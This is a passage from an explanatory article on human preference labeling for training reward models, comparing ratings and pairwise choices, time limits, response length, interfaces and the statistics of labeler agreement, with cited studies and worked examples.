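Binary choices also treat all differences as equal. If a new model words nine recipes slightly better than the old one but tells the tenth user to eat raw kidney beans, which are toxic, it still wins nine comparisons out of ten. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) therefore argues for collecting numerical values, based on willingness to pay, for how much better one response is than another. A model trained on these values estimated differences in reward with 56% less error than one trained on choices. This is encouraging, but the test favored the first model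 if error was measured against the same kind of values. The paper acknowledges that combining values from different people raises the problem of normalization again.

Comparisons can also exaggerate superficial differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested AI judges on responses with added distracting features. The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared responses directly and in 9% when they scored them separately. People may react differently, and separate scoring may produce fewer flips partly because a distraction can make two scores equal without reversing their order. Still, a labeler comparing two similar recipes side by side may well choose based on formatting she would hardly notice in either one alone.

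### When ratings and choices conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, independently, direct choices between the same responses. On 500 pairs that people judged, the two kinds of label matched only 40.6% of the time, which they describe as an inconsistency problem.

Only 14.2% of pairs were reversals, in which people rated one response higher but chose the other. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. By the soft measure, which counts only reversals as disagreement, the two formats agreed about 86% of the time, close to the 88% that Dsouza and Kovatchev found.

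Ratings and direct choices gave the same answer 40.6% of the time. Given how often each format produced each answer, unrelated labels would match 33% of the time, so the kappa is only 0.11. Bansal and colleagues also compared one labeler's direct choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. In 45% of the comparisons between ratings and choices, only one format produced a tie, so the same half credit gives about 63% agreement (40.6 + 45 / 2). The two formats therefore conflicted about as much as people did when they all made direct choices, and noisy labels could explain most of the inconsistency.

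Some of the paper's other evidence fits this explanation. Pairs of responses with inconsistent labels were closer in quality, and people disagreed more about which was better. Bansal and colleagues also asked labelers for their reasons and found cases where the formats seemed to bring out different priorities. In one, people who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately penalized the dense one for not following the instructions. In the abstract's example, however, density helped in ratings and accuracy mattered more in comparisons, so there may be no general pattern.

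The label format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, one on ratings and one on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. They measured how often people preferred these picks to another model's responses.

| How people judged the results | Gain from the model trained on ratings | Gain from the model trained on choices |
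|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Separate ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on choices looks twice as effective under direct comparison, but separate ratings show almost no difference. A developer who trains and tests with the same format could therefore overestimate an improvement. This is a reason to test with a second format, although the models were weak by today's standards and the size of the effect may be different now.

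In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ratings and preferences matched much more closely. People rated both responses and then chose between them in the same task. Their combined preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, compared with 0.55 for individual students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. The higher correlation doesn't show that the formats are interchangeable, because averaging several labelers removes noise, and someone who has just given recipe A a 4 and recipe B a 3 will naturally choose A.

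Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a consistent preference, which the paper presents as evidence that comparisons can detect finer differences. They may, but the method could produce the same result even if labelers were guessing. Labelers had no tie option, and the researchers collected three to five labels per pair and kept the three closest. If labelers choose at random between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better", three labels will all match 25% of the time. With four labels, at least three will match 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three will always match. To show that the preferences were real, the researchers would have to check them against labels that they hadn't used in the selection.

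### A separate confidence threshold for each labeler

On the nine-point confidence scale that Stiennon and colleagues used, labelers could differ in how much of the scale they used, just as they do with ratings. A cautious labeler might mark 7 when she is almost certain that the second summary is better, while a bold one might mark 9 on a guess. If the researchers had kept only labels at the ends of the scale, they would have kept the bold labeler's guesses and discarded the cautious labeler's best judgments.

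This is why each labeler had their own threshold, set so that labels above it would match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. The cautious labeler's threshold might be two steps from the middle, and the bold labeler's might be four. Unlike dividing by a labeler's spread, this method ties the scale to an outside standard.

The 80% is an average over all labels above the threshold, so those just above it may be less reliable. Estimating the rate accurately also takes a lot of researcher time. With 50 checked labels, an observed rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is enough to put the threshold at the wrong step.

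The standard is also the researchers' preference, so a labeler who reliably prefers brief summaries might never reach 80% if the researchers prefer thorough ones, however sure she is.

### Strength of preference in Llama and HelpSteer

For Llama 2, Meta required labelers to choose a response and then rate it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". The last option works as a tie but still records which response the labeler leaned toward. On Meta's own test data, its helpfulness reward model predicted the chosen response in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better or unsure" pairs. Labelers also agreed with each other more often when the two responses were more distinct, so the ratings helped show which choices were reliable.

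Meta used them in training by adding a margin m to the usual loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected) − m)

A stronger preference gets a larger m. With no margin, a lead of 1 for recipe A gives a loss of 0.31. With m = 1, the same lead gives a loss of 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The margin helped most when the responses were clearly different. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for the next generation because it helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta still filtered out pairs with similar responses. For some prompts, it also had people edit the chosen response to create a third version that ranked above both originals.

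*HelpSteer2-Preference* tested another way to use preference strength, multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, this scored 92.7, while ordinary training on choices and training with an added margin both scored 91.5. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The highest of these scores, 93.7, came from training the ratings model further on the weighted preferences. These gaps are small, and Wang and colleagues have since argued that RewardBench is too easy and contains artifacts that can bias its results.

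Less is public about Meta's later models, but the HelpSteer scale is still in use. Lambert describes the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the same six steps and the option to reject both responses. The scale is hard to use consistently. In the predecessor to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, weighted kappa was 0.489 before any filtering, not far above the 0.43 that Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reached.

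The newer dataset also suggests that whole groups of labelers can use a strength scale differently. One vendor labeled general, science and coding prompts, and its labels clustered around "better" in either direction. Another vendor labeled multilingual prompts, and its labels clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its labelers to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses.

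The spread of the ratings affects kappa. The multilingual data had a kappa of 0.857, against 0.896 for general prompts. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, the multilingual kappa would have been about 0.90 if the ratings had been as spread out as those for general prompts and the disagreements had stayed the same size. The multilingual labelers may have been just as consistent. A vendor could raise its kappa by encouraging labelers to give more extreme ratings, provided that they mostly chose the same side.

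### Which format suits which use

| Use | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Training a reward model | Strength of preference |
| Finding out whether people notice a difference between two models | Choice with a tie |
| Deciding whether responses are good enough, or tracking quality over time | Separate ratings with defined points |
| Judging many responses to one prompt | Ranking, or ratings if there are too many to rank |
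| Collecting many quick votes on each pair | Forced choice |

For training data, asking for strength of preference is a good default because the designer can discard the strength later but can't recover it from a plain choice. The extra question takes time, so it is worth asking only if the designer will use the answer to weight pairs, filter them or decide where to collect more labels. Ratings are a poor substitute if the designer needs choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found in early experiments that preferences inferred from ratings worked less well for training than direct ones.

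Ratings are more useful than comparisons for evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers usually preferred the best model's summaries to human-written ones, but when they rated summaries on a seven-point scale, they gave that model the top score only 45% of the time. A comparison could not have shown how often the summaries could be improved. The guidelines described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant, and capped accuracy at 5 if the summary contained anything that wasn't in the original post. Definitions like these make generous and strict labelers less likely to apply different standards.

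A designer can also combine formats. *PRE* (2024), a study of AI evaluators, had people rate summaries from 1 to 5, then compare two summaries directly only if they had the same rating. This saves effort, but it counts every difference in ratings as a preference, even a one-point difference that may be noise. For preference data, it may be better to have labelers compare every pair and answer one question about the winner, such as whether the user could safely follow the recipe. This would take labelers only a few more seconds, and the designer would know when the better response was still bad.

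## Time limits and response length

Tight deadlines and long responses both reduce the share of the text that labelers read and check. Agreement then rises or falls depending largely on whether they all skip the same parts.

Suppose a user asks for a three-day plan for Rome. Response A is 900 words long and, near the end, schedules the Vatican Museums for a Sunday, when they are usually closed. Response B is 300 words long and gets the opening days right. Labelers pick B if they find the mistake and A if they miss it.

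If each labeler has time to check 40% of response A, chosen independently at random, two labelers both find the mistake 16% of the time and both miss it 36% of the time, so they agree 52% of the time. If everyone instead reads from the top and stops after 40%, before reaching the mistake, they all wrongly pick A and agree 100% of the time.

### How haste lowers accuracy

Psychologists often explain quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, which *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies to preference labels. In this model, a labeler starts with no evidence for either response. As she considers them, evidence builds toward the better one at an average rate called the drift, which depends on the difference in quality. Noise makes the evidence fluctuate. She chooses a response when the evidence for it reaches a threshold. If she hurries,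 her threshold drops, and noise is more likely to make her choose the worse response.

With drift and noise both set to 1, the model gives:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × threshold))

average time = threshold × tanh(threshold)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 toward 1 as the threshold grows. The table's last column uses the earlier agreement formula. All the numbers illustrate the model and are not data.

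| Threshold | Average time | Accuracy | Agreement between two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.93 | 98% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 73% | 61% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts the time by 70% but lowers accuracy by 15 points and agreement by 18 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 takes two and a half times as long and improves accuracy by only 10 points.

The threshold multiplies the quality gap from the earlier model of close pairs, so halving the threshold makes a labeler as erratic as halving the gap in every pair would. Labelers also spend the most time on the closest pairs, where time helps least. With a threshold of 1, a clear pair with a drift of 3 takes 0.33 units of time on average, while an exact tie takes 1 unit and still ends in a random choice.

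The model suits quick choices better than choices that require long reading. A labeler comparing the Rome plans doesn't gather evidence at a steady rate, because the mistake about Sunday comes near the end. Sawarni and colleagues add a separate delay for taking in the options, and note that for language, this delay may depend on the text. Their experiments used simulated data and images.

That delay makes small changes to a deadline matter more. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, the two Rome plans take five minutes to read. Shortening the deadline from six minutes to five and a half, a cut of 8%, halves the time left to compare them, from one minute to 30 seconds.

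### How haste can raise agreement

Labelers in a hurry may also choose by something they can see at a glance, such as length. As another hypothetical example, suppose the longer response is better in half of the pairs. Each labeler picks the longer response without reading in some share of the pairs, and judges the rest with the hurried accuracy of 73%.

| Choices made by length alone | Accuracy | Agreement |
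|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 61% |
| Half | 62% | 65% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |
| All | 50% | 100% |

Labelers who make three quarters of their choices by length alone agree as often as the unhurried labelers in the first table, but they pick the better response only 56% of the time, compared with 88% for the unhurried labelers. A designer who tracked only agreement would miss this drop in accuracy.

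No published experiment appears to have varied the time limit for preference labels and measured both agreement and accuracy. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study favored longer responses, but nobody tested whether a lack of time was the reason. The evidence about deadlines comes from other tasks and is mixed.

### Experiments with deadlines

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Time limits improved the workers' agreement with editors' judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. In his thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena suggests that a moderate limit might work best because workers with too little time can't judge accurately, while a generous limit may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers.

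The workers' increased agreement with the editors is better evidence than increased agreement among the workers would have been, because a shortcut that only the workers used would have moved them away from the editors. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that the editors also used.

In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) gave participants 15, 30 or 60 seconds per document and found no significant difference in the quality of their judgments. The document disappeared when time ran out, but participants could still answer, so the deadline limited reading more than thinking. They also judged paragraph-long excerpts at least as well as full documents, and in most cases better. An algorithm had already done part of the search by picking the excerpts that seemed most relevant.

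Relevance is probably easier to judge quickly than preference. One of Rahbariasl's topics was attacks by black bears, and someone who finds a paragraph about an attack can mark the document as relevant and stop reading. A labeler comparing two plans for a trip to Rome has to read both in full, because a plan with a good first paragraph may still have a mistake in the last one.

Reading comprehension is closer to preference labeling in this respect. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), workers answered questions about long passages, some with the help of written arguments. The researchers first allowed 60 seconds, then raised the limit to 90 for some items after workers complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time. Accuracy was higher with longer limits, most clearly for workers who saw only the passage. The study measured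 accuracy, not agreement, but it is a good reason not to apply the 30-second result to long responses.

Designers can also try to make up for haste by collecting more labels. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), crowd workers classified images under limits on viewing time, and combining several workers' labels largely preserved quality. In the drift-diffusion example, a majority of five hurried labelers is right about 88% of the time, the same as one unhurried labeler. But the five take about one and a half times as long in total, not counting the time each needs to read the responses. Extra labels also can't correct errors caused by a shortcut that the labelers share.

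### Interpreting labeling speed

Many labeling interfaces could record how long each choice takes, but in the drift-diffusion model, speed alone doesn't show whether a label is careless. For a given pair and threshold, a labeler's fast choices are as accurate as her slow ones. Speed is related to accuracy only when the pairs or the labelers differ, and the relation can go in either direction. A slow choice may mean that the pair is close, which makes an error more likely, or that the labeler has a high threshold, which makes an error less likely.

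Crowd data show a similarly mixed pattern. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) examined a task in which workers matched names in text to the things they referred to. Slower workers were more accurate on some items, less accurate on others, and about equally accurate on the rest. A rule that deleted the fastest labels would therefore remove errors from some items and good answers from others. A very short cutoff is safer, because nobody can read the 1,200 words of the two Rome plans in ten seconds.

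Response times might also help distinguish a near tie from a pair that divides people. Suppose labelers with a threshold of 1 split evenly on two pairs. If the first pair is an exact tie, they take 1 unit of time on average. If half of them strongly prefer one response in the second pair and half the other, with drifts of 2 and −2, they take 0.48 units on average.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* to estimate the average strength of preference even when each anonymous labeler makes only one choice. Suppose 75% of people slightly prefer the long Rome plan (a drift of 0.5) and 25% strongly prefer the short one (a drift of −2). With a threshold of 1, the long plan wins about 55% of the votes. But the average preference is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, which slightly favors the short plan. Researchers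 can't detect this from votes alone, but they can with response times, because people who strongly prefer the short plan choose it quickly.

The method depends on all labelers having the same threshold. A labeler who lowers her threshold to finish early also chooses quickly, so her haste would look like a strong preference. Differences in reading speed could cause a similar error. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, not on comparisons of long text. They report that standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, which helps explain why there is so little evidence about how speed affects preference labels.

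### Pay and fatigue

Paying per comparison rewards speed. In the drift-diffusion example, a labeler who lowers her threshold from 1 to 0.5 finishes 3.3 times as many comparisons per hour and earns proportionally more, while her accuracy falls from 88% to 73%. The incentive to rush is weaker if she still reads everything first. If reading takes as long as her original decision did, she earns only about 1.5 times as much.

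Several projects have paid for time instead, as Stiennon and colleagues did. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), a Google study, used in-house labelers who earned a daily rate regardless of how many items they finished. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people check long summaries, paid freelancers an hourly rate for the time they took, even when they ran half an hour to an hour over the estimate. None of the three projects compared its scheme with payment per item, so the size of the effect on agreement is unknown.

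An hourly rate doesn't help much if the employer refuses to pay for slow work. In 2026 bianet, an Istanbul-based news site, interviewed a freelancer who had evaluated AI systems for a leading lab through a labor broker. She said the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under such a rule, a labeler who needs 11 minutes for a 10-minute task has to guess or work for nothing. This is one anonymous worker's account, and it contains no data on label quality.

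Tired labelers, like those facing a deadline, may settle for less evidence. The workers in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* kept up a steady effort throughout the task, but they were classifying images, which is less demanding than comparing pages of text. In their fact-checking study, Metropolitansky and Larson split most of the work into two batches over five days to limit fatigue, but they didn't test whether this helped.

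Practice makes fatigue harder to detect. In one of Krishna and colleagues' experiments, labelers checking a summary one clause at a time took a median of 116 seconds on the first five clauses and 41 seconds overall. They were slower at first because they were getting to know the source. Someone who speeds up during a shift may be learning, tiring or both. A designer could separate the two effects by giving labelers the same pairs in different orders. If agreement on a pair is lower among labelers who see it late in a shift, fatigue is the likelier explanation.

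### Total length and difference in length

Labelers can miss more when a pair of responses is longer in total, and a difference in length between the two affects what they notice first. Two responses of 600 words take as long to read as responses of 900 and 300 words, but the second pair also gives labelers an obvious difference to react to.

People judging long texts often don't read them in full. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites a study in which judging a document's relevance took about 10 seconds for 100 words and 25 seconds for 1,000. Reading the longer documents in full would have required a pace of 2,400 words a minute, so participants must have skimmed them. The paper also cites two studies that found no significant link between a document's length and the time people spent on it. Preference labelers may read more carefully, but a response ten times as long may not get ten times as much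 attention.

Agreement probably falls as the total length of the responses grows, because labelers can miss different things. Studies of preference labels rarely report agreement by length, so this is hard to check. Reporting is poor even in research on long summaries, where length is the main difficulty. Krishna and colleagues surveyed this research and found 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries, but only 12 reported how well the labelers agreed.

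Agreement can be high even when labelers have a lot to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), two labelers read each of 40 whole books, wrote their own summaries, and then rated summaries written by several OpenAI models. They agreed on which model's summary was better nearly 80% of the time. But they had far more time than most preference labelers get, and the models varied widely in size and training, which may have made many pairs easy to judge.

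Metropolitansky and Larson's labelers checked each claim against nine or ten news articles, yet they agreed more than the labelers in the earlier fact-checking study, who worked from passages of at most 20 sentences. This suggests that text length is only one of several influences on agreement. It doesn't show that longer sources help, because the two studies used different labelers and claims.

A difference in length between two responses can raise or lower agreement. Agreement is high if nearly all labelers prefer the longer response, and no better than chance if half prefer detail and half prefer brevity. Yang and colleagues' results resemble the first case. Zhang and colleagues' results resemble the second, since length was the most common apparent cause of disagreement in the divided pairs they examined. An average over all pairs could hide both effects.

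Wu and colleagues tried to stop labelers from rewarding length for its own sake by asking, "how good is this summary, given that it is X words long?" They worried that if labelers preferred longer summaries, the model would learn to write the longest ones allowed. The question makes sense for summaries, which have a set purpose and a length limit, but it is harder to apply to the Rome plans because the user didn't say how much detail to include. A labeler who judged each plan against others of its length wouldn't consider whether 900 words was too many, which may be what the user cares about most.

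Designers can instead pair responses of similar length. This removes length as a shortcut without asking labelers to ignore it, but the labels then can't show how long users want responses to be.

### Judging small units

Labelers can also judge a long response in parts. Krishna and colleagues tested this for faithfulness, or whether a summary contains only what its source supports. They split 120 summaries, typically a little over 200 words long, into short units, often single clauses. Three people marked each unit as faithful or not, and a summary's score was the share of faithful units. The researchers compared these scores with ratings of whole summaries. The table shows how far labelers' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

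| Summaries | Rated whole | Judged by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so the smaller spread didn't come from measuring something completely different. The advantage was smallest when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases. Labelers then had to decide whether a paraphrase was accurate, and smaller units don't make that decision easier.

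The table probably overstates how much people's judgments improved. The whole-summary ratings for the stories came from different people in an earlier study. For the biomedical articles, the whole-summary ratings used a five-point scale. If a 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 100, each step is worth 25 points, so the standard deviation is about 12 even when one of three labelers differs from the other two by only one step.

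Averaging by itself also shrinks the spread. If a summary has 20 clauses and each labeler misjudges a random 10% of them, two labelers would disagree on 18% of the clauses. Yet the standard deviation of their total scores would be only about 7 points, because many errors cancel out. This helps if the designer needs a score for the whole summary, but it doesn't mean the labelers agreed about which clauses were wrong.

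Checking every clause takes more work, so Krishna and colleagues tried using only a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked summaries in much the same order as the full set, with a Kendall correlation (a measure of how well two rankings match) of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between labelers rose by 30% to 40%. Checking a random half of the Rome plan would miss the mistake about Sunday half of the time, so sampling is better for estimating average quality than for choosing between two particular responses.

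Clause scores also weight every clause equally. In a plan with 60 clauses, one wrong opening day lowers the score by less than 2%, though it could ruin a day of the trip. A preference labeler could check the clauses first and then make an overall choice, but Krishna and colleagues didn't test that.

Wu and colleagues divided the reading differently. Their model summarized sections of a book, then summarized those summaries, and so on until it had covered the whole book. At each stage, labelers compared two summaries against the model's input, which could itself be a set of summaries. Having labelers read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per comparison.

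This makes each comparison manageable, but labelers can't catch an error that an earlier summary introduced, because the error is now part of their source text. They could agree that a summary is faithful to its source when both texts are wrong about the book. Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries of the parts, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from stage to stage.

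### Interfaces and reading order

A better interface might help labelers find what matters in a long text, but the results so far are disappointing. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 of 100 summary clauses and asked people to find them. Some labelers saw the source with possibly relevant sentences highlighted by an algorithm, some saw highlights chosen by the researchers, and some saw none.

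| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time per clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds |
| Chosen by an algorithm | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds |
| Chosen by researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds |

These differences are small, and the highlights clearly saved time only on the first few clauses. Most labelers who later described their experience said they still needed to read the whole source. Highlights could also do harm by steering all labelers to the same sentences, making them agree more but miss the same errors elsewhere.

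Gooding and colleagues tested a highlighting tool on a task much closer to preference labeling. Six trained labelers chose the best of five summaries on a plain interface. They then used a new one that was easier to read and could highlight every occurrence of a word in the article and the summaries. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46. (The paper's results for individual pairs of labelers average 0.57 and 0.44, which is the same drop.)

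The new interface also came with a harder task, because labelers now ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked instead of picking one. They had used the old interface for six months and had no experience with the new one, and kappa recovered to 0.52 in the last 100 items, so the tool itself may not have caused the drop. One labeler never highlighted anything, and their average kappa with the others went from 0.44 to 0.46. Among the other five, it fell from 0.63 to 0.43. This might mean that highlighting led labelers to focus on different parts of the text, but the labeler who didn't highlight had agreed least with the others to begin with, so their kappa had less room to fall.

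All six labelers said highlighting was useful, including the one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel obliged to praise a new tool, so records of what people do are better evidence than their opinions. The records also showed that agreement was related to how often labelers changed their top choice before submitting. An interface could log these changes without extra work for the labeler and use them to flag pairs that need another opinion.

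Reading order may also matter. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers interpret each summary before seeing the original post, which put them in the position of the summary's intended reader. This step adds a writing task to every comparison, and its separate effect on agreement is unknown. It suits summaries better than the Rome plans, which have no source document to hold back.

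## Testing a protocol and checking what its agreement means

A user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Response A explains in three sentences how to boil vinegar and water in the kettle and then rinse it. Response B is longer and friendlier but suggests adding a splash of bleach, which gives off toxic chlorine gas when mixed with vinegar. The labelers' only instruction is to pick the better response. Several pick B, and agreement across the project is 73%. The designer then adds an instruction to check for advice that could hurt someone. The next month, agreement is 78%.

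Agreement may have risen because of the new sentence in the guidelines, because the second month's pairs were easier, or because a careless labeler left. To find out whether the sentence was the cause, the designer has to run both versions of the guidelines at the same time. Even then, a higher agreement rate wouldn't show that the labels are more accurate or that a reward model learns more from them.

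### Setting up a fair comparison

The two versions of the protocol should differ in only one respect. Gooding and colleagues changed both the interface and the task in their highlighting study, so we can't tell which change lowered agreement. A designer who wants to test both the safety sentence and a tie option needs four groups of labelers, one for each combination.

Labelers should be assigned to groups at random. If the most experienced people get the new guidelines first, the comparison also measures their experience. Each person should also use only one version of the guidelines, because someone who has read the warning about dangerous advice can't forget it when they go back to the old version.

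Both groups should judge the same pairs, because a difference in their shares of near ties would change agreement by itself. They also have to work independently. If they share a chat room, a labeler's question about bleach could reveal the new rule to the group working without it.

The designer should decide how to count ties before the test starts, because the same labels can produce very different agreement rates depending on that choice. The data should keep every label with an anonymous code for its labeler. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a comparison of labels from crowd workers and experts, could not use two further public datasets because one had only one participant's rating for each conversation and the other had combined scores with no labeler identities.

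### How many pairs and labelers a test needs

The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of pairs each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 73% to 78%:

n = 7.85 × (0.197 + 0.172) / 0.05² ≈ 1,160

With two labels per pair in each group, the test takes about 4,640 labels. Smaller effects need far more.

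| True change in agreement | Pairs per group |
|---|---|
| 73% to 75% | 7,550 |
| 73% to 78% | 1,160 |
| 73% to 83% | 270 |

A test with 200 pairs per group would detect the five-point rise about 21% of the time, so a small pilot that finds no difference is very weak evidence that none exists.

The formula treats the two groups' pairs as unrelated, so it overestimates how many pairs are needed when both groups judge the same ones. Suppose 46% of pairs are obvious and labelers guess on the rest. If the new sentence makes another 10% of all pairs obvious, agreement rises from 73% to 78%. About 840 pairs are then enough if the designer compares the groups pair by pair, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

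Having few labelers is a bigger problem, and the formula doesn't account for it. Suppose each group has 20 people whose rates of agreement with colleagues vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. One group may get more like-minded people by luck, so with 1,160 pairs, the chance of detecting the five-point rise falls from 80% to about 48%. Even unlimited pairs would raise it only to 75%, while 100 people per group would raise it to about 72% with the original 1,160 pairs.

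*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect on real ratings. For one measure on the DICES dataset, the best number of labelers rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for the same people rating multiple items. Giving separate teams separate batches also made a reliable result harder to get, because each team's labeling habits affected the data.

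The designer can allow for both sources of uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on thousands of random resamples of the data. Each resample draws pairs and labelers with replacement, uses the same pairs for both groups, and recalculates the difference in agreement. The middle 95% of these differences gives the interval. *Whose Gold?* resampled the same items for both sets of labels. If a resample includes the same labeler twice, the calculation must not compare her labels with themselves, because they would always agree.

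### Changing the protocol or collecting more labels

A designer can also improve the labels by collecting three per pair and taking a majority vote. In Stiennon and colleagues' summary project, this raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The simple model of independent errors predicts almost the same gain:

1. Two labelers agreed on 72% of comparisons. Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72 gives p ≈ 0.83, the chance that one labeler is right.
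2. A majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92.
3. If a researcher is also right 83% of the time, the majority and the researcher match when both are right or both are wrong: 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78.

The rise in agreement is evidence against the idea that labelers simply guessed on every pair that wasn't obvious, though the close match doesn't prove that the model is correct. If they had guessed, a majority of three guesses would have matched the researchers no more often than a single guess, and agreement would have stayed at 72%. Labelers probably leaned the same way as the researchers on many of the pairs that split them.

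Further votes add less. In the same model, a majority of five would match a researcher 81% of the time and a majority of seven 82%. The limit is 83%, because the researcher makes mistakes too. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) also found diminishing returns beyond about six to eight people in simulations of image labeling. Consensus was lower when labelers belonged to opposing camps of similar size, even when there were more labelers.

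If new guidelines raise a single labeler's agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, they help as much as the two extra votes did. Which option is cheaper depends on the number of pairs to label. Suppose each label costs $1, and the guidelines cost $5,000 to write and test, plus an extra 30% per label. For 10,000 pairs, the guidelines add $8,000 and the extra votes add $20,000. For 1,000 pairs, the guidelines add $5,300 and the extra votes add $2,000.

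Voting and guidelines also correct different mistakes. If most labelers don't know that mixing bleach and vinegar is dangerous, collecting more votes won't correct the error, but a sentence in the guidelines could.

Designers can save money by collecting fewer repeat labels. *Minority Reports* (2025) tested a policy for pruning them on two image datasets and found that it could cut costs by 35% while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority labels. Such a policy would suit preference data if the designer only wants the majority choice, but not if the reward model is supposed to learn how divided people were.

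### Whether higher agreement trains better reward models

Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve their training data by removing either low-confidence labels or the labels from labelers with poorer agreement rates. They report that this generally made the reward model less accurate, but give no figures. The loss may simply come from having fewer labels to train on.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) varied the level of agreement while keeping the size of the training set fixed. From Stiennon and colleagues' data, they drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mix, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons drawn at random. The model trained on the balanced mix was the most accurate,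 and the one trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst.

They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the Kendall correlations, where 1 means a model and the experts ranked everything in the same order.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
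| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced mix | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a range of agreement levels works better than high agreement alone. They suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial differences. The results for coherence and relevance support this conclusion, but those for factual consistency strongly contradict it. A developer who mainly wants to avoid answers like the one about bleach might prefer the high-agreement set. Averaged over all four qualities, the random sample did best (0.63, against 0.57 for both the mix and the highest agreement), which is an argument for not selecting by agreement at all.

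The study compared kinds of pairs, not protocols. Pairs can have low agreement because the summaries are close, and a model may need to learn from some of those pairs. This doesn't mean careless labeling is harmless, and Gooding and Mansoor still advise designers to encourage good agreement during collection.

A more recent test gives similar results. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, three people independently judged how engaging the responses in each pair were. The team then trained reward models on different selections of the labels. The table shows the models' accuracy on test pairs where all three people agreed.

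| Training labels | Model that scores each response alone | Model that compares both |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

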